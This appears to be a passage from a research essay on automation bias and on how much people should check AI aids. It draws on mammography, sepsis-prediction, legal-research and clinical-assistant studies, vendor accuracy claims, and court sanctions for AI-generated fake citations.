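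The result most relevant to checking comes from 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software. Their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high when they used it. For a radiologist who catches 87% of cancers unaided, that would mean catching about 78% with the software, though the confidence interval runs from almost no loss to a loss of about 20 percentage points. Differences in skill can't easily explain the gap, because the same people did both kinds of reading. Reduced vigilance could explain it, but so could differences between the clinics where they used the software and those where they didn't.

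Test conditions probably made the software look more useful than it is in practice. Readers in a test follow the protocol and examine the whole image before they look at the marks, while a busy radiologist may go straight to the marks. Test sets also contain many cancers, so marks are right more often and readers expect to find something. Tests are also too short for readers to get used to the software. The manufacturers' figures could still be accurate, because software can mark about 90% of cancers, as earlier evaluations of ImageChecker had found, without helping radiologists find any more of them.

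The software did better when it replaced a second reader. In Britain, two people usually read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomized trial, concluded that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two readers. There the software only had to match what a second person adds, whereas in America, where radiologists mostly read alone, it had to improve on a careful single reading.

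### Wrong ratings and experienced radiologists

Newer AI can rate a whole mammogram instead of marking spots, which gives the radiologist a conclusion to accept or reject. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how much wrong conclusions affect radiologists' ratings. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

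| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, more experienced radiologists did much better, but even the most experienced rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly.

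A rough estimate from these figures is that, over the 40 mammograms, inexperienced radiologists were right 62% of the time, moderately experienced ones 64% and very experienced ones 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The first two groups would have done better by copying, because they overrode some right suggestions while accepting most of the wrong ones. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study had a similar problem with an AI that was 85% accurate.

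These numbers don't measure the harm from having an AI, since the table contains no unaided ratings. Part of the drop comes from losing the help that a correct suggestion gives. A wrong rating also isn't always a missed cancer, and a product that was wrong about 30% of the time would be unlikely to stay in clinical use. Still, ten correct answers in a row and the belief that the product was real were enough for these radiologists to rely on it, without a certificate or a famous brand.

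### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence on net effects is a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Gommers and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is usual in Sweden. For the other half, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. People still decided whether to call a woman back.

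Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. The remaining cancers were "interval" cancers, diagnosed between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. Over the next two years, 82 interval cancers appeared in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of only 11. Many of the extra cancers found with AI would probably have been detected at a later screening, and finding them early may help those women. Some might never have caused harm. The trial firmly rules out a large rise in missed cancers, but it doesn't yet show how much the extra detection improves women's health.

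This result is consistent with Dratsch and Alberdi, because a net gain can coexist with automation bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI flags 90 of 100 cancers. Without it, radiologists would find 75 of the 100, including 5.5 of the ten that the AI misses. With it, they find 88% of the flagged cancers but only three of the ten missed ones, because a low score reassures them. Their total rises to about 82, since they find almost ten more of the cancers the AI flags and only 2.5 fewer of those it misses.

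Alberdi and colleagues deliberately filled their test with cases where the software failed, and Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. Both designs are good for detecting automation bias but poor for judging how much it matters overall. The Swedish trial is better for judging the overall effect because it counted outcomes for all the women, but it didn't measure how long radiologists looked at low-risk images or how many cancers they missed because of a reassuring score. A second reader might have caught some of the 82 interval cancers.

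The way the trial assigned human readings may also have limited the damage. A second reader checked the images where cancer was most likely, and one radiologist read each of the others, so the trial did not depend on two people staying alert through thousands of images that the AI had scored as low-risk. A lawyer who buys an AI research assistant has no such arrangement unless her firm decides which answers a second person must read.

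The trial is therefore evidence for one AI system, used in one way, in a screening program with experienced readers. It shows that a specialized tool can greatly reduce human effort and still improve the result, a real possibility that anyone making the argument about reduced checking has to accept. The result may not carry over to an American radiologist who reads alone, or to a hospital that uses the same AI to drop human readings altogether.

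### A vendor's accuracy figure in another hospital

All these calculations depend on how often the aid is right, and buyers often have only the seller's figure for that. The best-known medical example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, built the model into its software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

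Epic's own documents list an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports an area under the curve of 0.63, based on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

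At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alert for 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts would have been right. The patients whom the model could have helped most were those with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time. It flagged 183 of them, or 7% of all sepsis patients.

Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and left out the tuning that a hospital should do before it uses the model. It also pointed to a health system in South Carolina where deaths among sepsis patients had fallen after the model was introduced. The reply has some merit, because a hospital can choose a different threshold and train its staff to respond well. But a new threshold can't raise the area under the curve, which already covers every possible threshold. Epic and the researchers had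 also defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap.

In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics. That dependence was a serious weakness because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises in response partly repeats the doctor's judgment.

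In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) used the original model to measure how much this matters. When they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. When they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the figure fell to 62%.

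None of these studies measured whether doctors watched patients less closely because of the model, so they provide no evidence of automation bias. They do help show how much checking the model needed. It gave no warning for two out of three patients with sepsis, which doctors could not have known from Epic's published figure. A doctor who took the absence of an alert as reassurance, as Alberdi's readers seem to have done with unmarked mammograms, would have been falsely reassured about those patients.

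## Legal research tools: claims, measured errors and unchecked filings

Like the hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model, lawyers who buy an AI research tool usually get their accuracy figures from the seller. Independent researchers have tested only a few legal products, and sellers have since replaced some of the versions tested. Most of these tests score only the tool's answers, so they don't measure how many errors a lawyer would catch.

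### What sellers promise

When legal publishers launched AI assistants in 2023 and 2024, they presented invented cases as a solved problem. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Casetext, which developed CoCounsel before Thomson Reuters bought the company, said its product "does not make up facts", according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). A Thomson Reuters executive said in early 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's assistant "to nearly zero".

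LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have since worded their claims more carefully. LexisNexis said in 2024 that it promised only hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. In *Beyond chatbots*, Thomson Reuters claims only that CoCounsel Legal's sources reduce the risk of hallucinations.

Other claims have become bolder. Thomson Reuters' *How consumer AI tools create hidden malpractice risks for law firms* puts CoCounsel Legal's accuracy at over 95% and that of consumer AI tools at 60–70%. It cites no test for either figure, and doesn't name the consumer tools or define accuracy. The company's advertising in *AI legal research comparison for small law firms* calls the product "Fiduciary-Grade AI" and invites lawyers to "cite with confidence". Software has no fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in another person's interest, such as the one a lawyer owes a client.

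If the 95% figure were right, the argument that the harm from less checking outweighs the benefit of fewer errors would fail for CoCounsel. Fewer than 5% of its answers would be wrong even if nobody checked them. Users of a consumer tool would have to catch between 83% and 88% of its errors to end up with as few wrong answers.

Some sellers also make claims about checking. Clio, which now owns Vincent AI, tells lawyers to verify every citation, but its *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* adds that links to sources let them do so "often in seconds per claim". Alexandra Smyth (2026), LexisNexis's general counsel, argues in *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?* that buyers should ask what a tool is built on and whether a lawyer can trace and verify its output, not how it performs on a benchmark.

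Traceable sources protect a client only if the lawyer checks them. Without a benchmark, she can't tell whether to expect an error in one answer in five or one in 500.

### Real citations, false statements

LexisNexis's answer about the fictional Judge Wilgarten cited a real case to support a false statement. In another answer, its assistant described a California rule on searching cars, from *Arturo D.*, as still valid, but linked to *People v. Lopez*, a real decision in which the court overturned that rule.

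Clio acknowledges that with retrieval, tools invent fewer authorities but misdescribe or misapply more real ones. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for testing. A claim would pass only if the cited authority supports it in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and at the right stage of a case.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and LexisNexis assistants often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. For example, an assistant might answer a question about temporary insanity in Missouri with a plausible summary and cite a case that does not say what the assistant claimed. This lawyer evidently reads the cases, even though the tools come from the profession's best-known publishers.

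Clio's "seconds per claim" is plausible for confirming that *Lopez* exists, but to learn that *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.*, a lawyer has to read the *Lopez* decision or look up the later history of *Arturo D.*

Magesh and colleagues found several answers in which Westlaw's assistant stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which left users no link to follow. They suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the answer removes the source that would reveal the mistake.

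Software built to find citation errors also misses some of them. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and had an AI agent based on GPT-5, with access to legal databases, check the citations. The agent reliably caught cases that did not exist, but it missed 17% of the errors that misrepresented what a court decided and 47% of the wrong page references.

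### The 2024 test and the sellers' objections

Magesh and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of the publishers' assistants. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not later select the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Of the rest, 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

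The researchers tested three legal products and GPT-4 on the questions between March and May 2024. They scored the answers by hand, using their broad definition of a hallucination. Another rater, who had not seen the original scores, agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 48.

The table's last column is calculated from the rounded figures in the other columns. It excludes incomplete answers, in which the tool refused to answer, did not address the question or gave no source.

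| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | About 47% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three, but it had no documents to consult. The comparison therefore shows what retrieval and a legal database add to a model without sources. It doesn't measure their benefit over a chatbot that can search the web.

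The advantage also shrinks when only direct answers are counted. Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI across all 202 questions, but only because it so often gave no usable answer. When the two Thomson Reuters products did answer directly, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. This matters for checking because a lawyer can copy a mistake into her brief only when the tool gives an answer, and almost half of the complete answers from two of the three products were wrong.

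Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers contain more statements that could be false and take lawyers longer to check in full.

Both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said its internal testing showed a lower hallucination rate. LLRX quotes a legal technology blog's complaint that the companies answered with unpublished data. The companies' objections still have some merit, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and say their rates do not estimate how often lawyers get hallucinations in ordinary use. A lawyer who mostly asks for summaries of uploaded documents might see far fewer.

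The products have also changed since the test. LexisNexis released a second version of its assistant shortly afterward and another product, Protégé, in January 2025. Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal that August. The rates of 17% to 33% therefore apply to earlier products, though lawyers and vendors still quote them. They disprove the companies' promises at the time, but a lawyer can't use them to decide how much to check the current products.

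### Newer tests

In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT, which could search the web. Large law firms supplied 200 questions typical of their work, along with model answers. Lawyers and law librarians scored the responses without knowing which product each came from.

The legal products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. ChatGPT was more accurate than the legal products' average on five of the ten types of question. The legal products averaged six points higher than ChatGPT on sources. ChatGPT did better on sources only for questions that needed the latest information, probably because it could search the open web while many legal tools are limited to their own databases.

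Better sources can make answers easier to check even if the answers are no more accurate. A lawyer can verify a claim faster with a link to the controlling decision than with a link to a blog post. The legal products' advantage may therefore be that their errors are easier to find. But lawyers lose that advantage if they trust the good sources so much that they don't open them.

Vals AI tested only products whose makers agreed to take part, and the makers could withdraw them before publication. It invited the most widely used vendors, but neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis is among the participants. Some companies had signed up for the legal research part of an earlier study and dropped out when that part became a separate study. The results may overstate how well legal products perform, since a company that expects a poor score has good reason to stay away. At least one participant is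 also a Vals AI customer.

In *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*, Thomson Reuters calls independent testing crucial and cites a Vals study in which CoCounsel did well at tasks such as summarizing documents. A good score for summaries doesn't show how well a product finds the law.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested both big publishers again, examining their features that survey the law of all 50 US states at once. LexisNexis advertises that its version does in minutes what used to take weeks. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether Alaska may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. They compared the answers with tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor had spent months compiling.

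Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. In an earlier study, a standard retrieval system built on a general model scored 66% or 70% (the paper gives both figures). STARA, a research tool built for searching statutes, scored 83%. Specialization therefore helped STARA a great deal but apparently didn't help Westlaw's tool or Lexis+ AI, the two products lawyers are most likely to have.

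The two commercial tools also made different kinds of errors. Westlaw's tool produced 596 false positives by treating laws on a similar subject as the law in question. Lexis+ AI had the opposite problem and found only 29% of the state laws listed in the Department of Labor's tables. A lawyer can discover Westlaw's mistakes by reading the statutes it cites, but to discover what Lexis+ AI left out, she has to search the other states' laws herself, which the tool was supposed to do for her.

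How a lawyer phrases a request can also affect the tool's accuracy. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all 50, it changed half of its answers to a set of 24 questions, and its accuracy on the set rose from 66% to 83%. A lawyer who ran only the 50-state survey would have no sign that a narrower question might get a more accurate answer.

This test has several weaknesses. It covers only one area of law. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it. Some of the researchers had helped develop STARA. The official tables were incomplete. The researchers reviewed 181 STARA answers that had been counted as false positives based on the tables and found that 135 were correct, which raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. They did not recheck all the commercial tools' answers. In a sample of three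 questions, only five of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives were correct, so a better answer key would probably not raise its score much.

General models now invent legal citations less often than they used to, though progress has not been steady. Liu and colleagues had eight versions of ChatGPT's default model write legal documents from the same 92 prompts. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. This share fell to 1.2% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures leave out real cases that the models misdescribed, so the full error rates are higher.

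### How much checking these figures call for

The result of the break-even formula depends heavily on whose figures one believes. The table assumes, as in the earlier example, that users check 80% of a general tool's answers and find 90% of the errors in those they check. It also assumes that the legal tool's errors are equally easy to spot.

| Source of the figures | Legal tool wrong | General tool wrong | Share of the legal tool's answers to check to break even |
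|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Under 5% | 30–40% | 0% |
| Vals AI | 19–22% | 20% | 78–83% |
| Afane and colleagues, Lexis+ AI | 36% | 30–34% | 82–85% |
| Afane and colleagues, Westlaw | 42% | 30–34% | 86–89% |

According to Thomson Reuters' figures, a lawyer could stop checking CoCounsel and still leave fewer errors than a careful chatbot user. The two independent tests imply that she would have to check a legal tool about as often as a chatbot, or slightly more often, to leave as few errors, so even a small drop in checking would leave more errors in her work.

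The rows are not fully comparable, because they cover different products and tasks. Vals AI also gave partial credit, so a score of 80% doesn't mean 20% of answers were wrong. The general system that Afane and colleagues tested was built by researchers and was not a chatbot that a lawyer could readily use. Still, neither independent test found a large enough gain in accuracy over a general model to make it safe to check much less.

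### *United States v. Farris*

The Farris case shows how a specialized tool's errors can reach a court. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug crimes in Kentucky and appealed the longer sentence he received for playing a leading role. Steven Howe represented him at public expense.

The Sixth Circuit judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They looked up its sources and found the three invented quotations. The briefs also misdescribed two of the court's own decisions. According to Howe's main brief, the court had reversed a longer sentence like Farris's in one case, but the court had upheld that sentence. In the other, the court had ruled for the defendant on a point about counting that was unrelated to Farris's appeal. Howe's briefs used the case to suggest that the defendant had directed nobody, although that defendant had admitted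 to being a director and supervisor.

The court ordered Howe to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain how he had written the briefs. He replied that a staff member had uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. He did the same with the reply brief, which repeated two of the invented quotations.

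Howe put a good deal of effort into adding to the tool's draft, but not into comparing it with its sources. Searching each cited source for the quoted words would have exposed the problem and would probably have taken a few minutes.

In its published opinion of April 2026, the court reminded lawyers that they must know how a technology can produce inaccuracies, "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". It cited the test by Magesh and colleagues in support. It also rejected the idea that citing real cases excused Howe's conduct, because the false quotations and misleading arguments had still reached the judges.

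Howe lost his fee for the appeal. The court removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the chief judge to consider discipline. Farris, who had not written any of the briefs, had to wait for a new lawyer to start again.

The court's warning about trusted providers fits the argument that a respected name makes users check less, but Howe gave a different explanation. He said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and had never used it in this way for an appeal. His office had acquired it only in August 2025. Unfamiliarity could just as well have made him more careful. He was also writing to judges who were about to decide on his punishment, so he may not have given all his reasons.

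### Other filings

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California insurance dispute, a lawyer prepared an outline with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. He sent it to colleagues at another firm, who used it in a brief without checking it or knowing that it came from AI. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. A special master appointed by the court to handle part of the dispute wrote that the authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he looked them up. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

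*Lacey* is weak evidence about specialized tools because the lawyer combined two of them with a general one, and the ruling doesn't establish which of the three generated the fake cases. The lawyers at the second firm trusted their colleague and didn't know that anyone had used AI, so they can't have relied on a product's name.

The South African case *Northbound Processing* (2025) is more relevant to the argument. Counsel had used a product called Legal Genius, and their written submissions cited cases that did not exist. The judge referred them to the profession's regulator. The product's seller reportedly claimed to have trained it exclusively on South African judgments and legislation. A language model trained only on real judgments can still invent a plausible case name, because it learns what case names look like as well as which ones exist. But the seller's claim could easily lead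 users to think that the tool would cite only real cases.

A firm's own tool can fail in the same way. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming fined three lawyers a total of $5,000 in a case involving the large injury firm Morgan & Morgan. One of them had used the firm's internal AI program, which generated the fake cases he cited. Thomson Reuters lists this among its examples of "consumer AI malpractice", although the program was not a consumer product. The lawyer may have assumed that his firm had vetted it, but the fine doesn't prove that he did.

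### Why court cases give no error rates

By July 2026, according to Clio, a database compiled by the researcher Damien Charlotin contained over 1,700 court decisions worldwide involving hallucinated material. But nobody can calculate a tool's error rate from this database without knowing how many filings lawyers drafted with the tool, including those with no known mistakes.

LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* roughly estimates one incident per 41,000 American court cases, dividing about 40 million cases since 2023 by the more than 955 known incidents. But the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and the 955 include only errors that somebody caught, so the true rate among filings drafted with AI could be many times higher.

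Comparing tools is harder still. Afane and colleagues note that most reported incidents involve consumer chatbots, not commercial legal research platforms. This might mean that the legal platforms are safer, or that more people write filings with chatbots, especially people without a lawyer, who often can't afford a legal database. Comparing plaintiffs with defendants raises a similar problem. Of 114 incidents that Stanford CIS examined, plaintiffs were responsible for 64 and defendants for 35, but this could be because plaintiffs use AI more, not because they check less.

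Invented cases are easier to spot than misdescribed real ones, so courts probably catch a larger share of the errors typical of chatbots than of those typical of legal tools. In Farris, the judges might have looked less closely if Howe had renamed the file.

These cases also cannot show that a label caused the lapse, because nobody knows what the same lawyer would have done with that draft from a chatbot. Lawyers fail to check chatbot output too, despite years of publicity about invented cases. Liu and colleagues cite several court cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time, which would affect their checking with any tool.

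### A trial that counted errors in finished work

The trial by Schwarcz and colleagues avoids most of these problems because the researchers knew how many assignments the participants had completed and looked for errors in all three groups of work. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry et al., 2024), the trial's December 2024 registration, describes six tasks of the kind junior lawyers do. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use Vincent AI, o1-preview or no AI for each task. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that 127 law students took part and gives the results in the table, except for the count without AI, which comes from vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025).

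| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Gain in quality, on four of six tasks | – | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Reduction in time, on five of six tasks | – | 14–37% | 12–28% |

This is the best evidence on whether a specialized legal tool leaves more errors in the final work. The counts reflect both how often the tool was wrong and how many of its errors the students caught. They therefore include any errors students missed because Vincent AI's legal branding made them less careful, and students still handed in fewer hallucinations with it than with the general model.

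These numbers are small, though. If the tasks were evenly divided, each group had about 250 assignments, so even the work done with o1-preview contained only about one hallucination per 23 assignments. If both AI tools were equally likely to leave hallucinations, a split at least as uneven as three to 11 would occur about 6% of the time. The difference between three hallucinations with Vincent AI and four without AI is too small to be meaningful by itself. vLex, which owned Vincent AI at the time, nevertheless announced that the tool hallucinated "even less than human researchers".

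Hallucinations are only one kind of error. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that Vincent AI did not improve the students' accuracy scores much on any task and lowered them on one. Most of the gain in quality came from clearer, better organized and more professional writing. Despite its hallucinations, o1-preview improved the legal analysis more.

It is also unclear how much of the result is due to specialization. Vincent AI could retrieve legal documents, while o1-preview worked without them. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) treats the trial as evidence that retrieval helps, and general chatbots now offer retrieval too. When Vals AI tested ChatGPT with web search a few months after the trial, it was as accurate as the legal products. A repeat of the trial with a current chatbot might find a smaller difference,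 or none.

The researchers had no obvious stake in the outcome. Two law firms and the universities paid for the trial, and the AI companies contributed only free access to their products.

Six assignments are too few, however, to show what happens after a year of daily use. In the cockpit experiments, people watched an aid less closely once it had worked steadily for a while. Similarly, a lawyer who has used Vincent AI for hundreds of questions and rarely noticed a mistake might check much less than a student trying it for the first time. She could then leave more errors in her work than the students did, even with a better version of the tool.

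## AI assistants for doctors: claims, measured accuracy and wrong advice

The independent tests of legal products gave little sign that the best-known specialized tools are more accurate than general models. Doctors can also choose between specialized and general tools. In June and July 2026, three research groups published comparisons of clinical AI assistants with general-purpose models, and they disagreed about which kind gives better answers.

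### How companies build and sell clinical assistants

A clinical assistant answers a doctor's typed question about, for example, a drug dose or the next test to order. Most use retrieval-augmented generation, searching guidelines, journal articles or expert summaries and linking to what they find. UpToDate Expert AI belongs to UpToDate, a reference work that doctors used long before chatbots existed. OpenEvidence is a younger company. It has content partnerships with the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, according to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors. These journals are among the most respected in medicine, and their names could reassure a doctor much as a legal publisher's name reassures a lawyer, but they don't guarantee that an answer reports the articles correctly.

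Sellers present AI assistants for doctors as a solution to the hallucinations of general models, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), an article for the health news site STAT. The FDA does not regulate these assistants, so doctors can judge them only by vendor claims and outside tests.

More than 80% of physicians use some AI tool in their practice, according to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, which also cites OpenEvidence's own estimate that 40% use its product. OpenEvidence is free for verified American clinicians and earns money from advertisements. An individual subscription that includes UpToDate Expert AI costs about $699 a year.

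In a 2026 press release, OpenEvidence presented its popularity as proof of quality, arguing that doctors "do not return to tools that fail them" and that a company earns their daily use "one accurate answer at a time". But doctors can only abandon a tool over errors they notice. In the study by Alberdi and colleagues, mammogram readers kept a good opinion of software that was missing two thirds of the cancers in the mammograms they read.

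### An advertised hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company after investigators concluded that its accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure in its marketing or to have an independent auditor assess the product. The company denied any wrongdoing and said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately.

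The attorney general did not announce a corrected rate, so the size of any exaggeration is unknown. The rate also depends on how "severe" is defined, and a company that sets that threshold can lower its rate without changing its product.

A claimed error rate this low gives staff little reason to check. Under the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, a nurse who believed the claim would spend one minute looking for a severe error only if missing one meant losing more than 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the same check would be worthwhile once a missed error meant losing about 17 hours. Nobody has reported whether staff at the hospitals that used the product read its summaries less carefully because of the claim.

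### The *Nature Medicine* comparison

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI against three general models, using only public test questions. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a much-revised version, with newer general models and human raters, as *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*.

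The final version has three parts. The first is 500 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The second is 500 items from HealthBench, a set of health conversations released by OpenAI, in which AI judges score each reply against criteria that physicians helped write. The third is 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone Health, the researchers' own institution, asked its internal version of GPT while caring for patients.

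GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than both clinical products on all three parts. For the real questions, 12 American clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system wrote them. Three clinicians rated each answer. The researchers also included the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. The scores and refusals in the table come from the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies.

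| System | Kind | Average rating (1–4) | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | Search summary | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical | 3.17 | 19% |

All 12 raters placed the general models above the clinical ones. They often disagreed about individual answers, but mostly by one point. The two products built for doctors did about as well as a free search feature.

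A lower rating doesn't necessarily mean more errors, though. The systems did not differ significantly in how often raters flagged harmful content or hallucinations. OpenEvidence scored worst on clarity, at 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. That conclusion seems too generous, because twelve of the raters' notes on its low-scoring answers mentioned missing safety-critical information, compared with two to four for each general model. These counts are rough, since notes were optional and the researchers sorted them into categories only afterwards.

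UpToDate's low score may largely reflect its refusals. If raters gave each refusal the lowest mark, the answers it did give averaged about 3.7, as good as Gemini's. A refusal makes the doctor look elsewhere but doesn't give them false information. A tool that declines a fifth of questions and answers the rest well could therefore lead to fewer errors overall.

If the clinical and general tools hallucinate equally often, checking the clinical tools less will let more errors through. But 100 questions are too few to establish that the rates are equal, because hallucinations were rare for every system and even a twofold difference might not have shown up.

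### What reviewers and vendors objected to

The journal's reviewers worried most about who had written and marked the test. OpenAI created HealthBench, and in the first version of the paper, an OpenAI model was the only judge and another OpenAI model came first. The researchers replaced the single judge with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three general models they were testing. One reviewer called this better but still circular, and the researchers agreed to treat the clinicians' ratings as their main evidence. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer Health, told Palmer that AI judges tend to "reward family resemblance".

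General models may also have seen the public questions and their answers during training. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes how OpenEvidence tried to show this by asking other models common test questions. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, complained that the study compared models trained on the answers with one whose developers had chosen to exclude them. This is a reasonable objection to the first two parts of the study, but not to the third, because NYU's questions had never been public. It is also hard to reconcile with the company's own marketing, since Contrary Research lists a perfect score on the licensing exam among OpenEvidence's achievements.

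Later testing gave the general models another advantage on the public questions. The researchers collected the clinical products' answers in autumn 2025 and the general models' answers in February 2026. They put the 100 real questions to all the systems in February.

In the final version, the researchers still could not access the general models and the clinical products in the same way. They queried the general models through a programming interface, which let them control the settings, but had to type each question into the clinical products' websites by hand because the companies offered them no such interface. Hidden instructions or length limits on those websites may have lowered the scores, but the websites' answers are still the ones that matter to doctors who use them.

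OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. According to Spichak, the company said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. It demanded a retraction. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the journal's policies required. A biased researcher could not easily have swayed the raters, because they didn't know which tool had written each answer. But bias could have affected the choice of the 100 questions, and the researchers published only examples of them. UpToDate similarly called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce.

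The study did not assess the quality of the citations. This omission matters more here than it did in the public argument, because better sources could make a clinical product's errors easier to find.

### Two studies in favor of clinical assistants

Three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, which they posted within two weeks. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence and gave them to OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Without naming the systems, they showed 149 American physicians pairs of answers to questions in the physicians' own specialties and asked which was better on each of five criteria.

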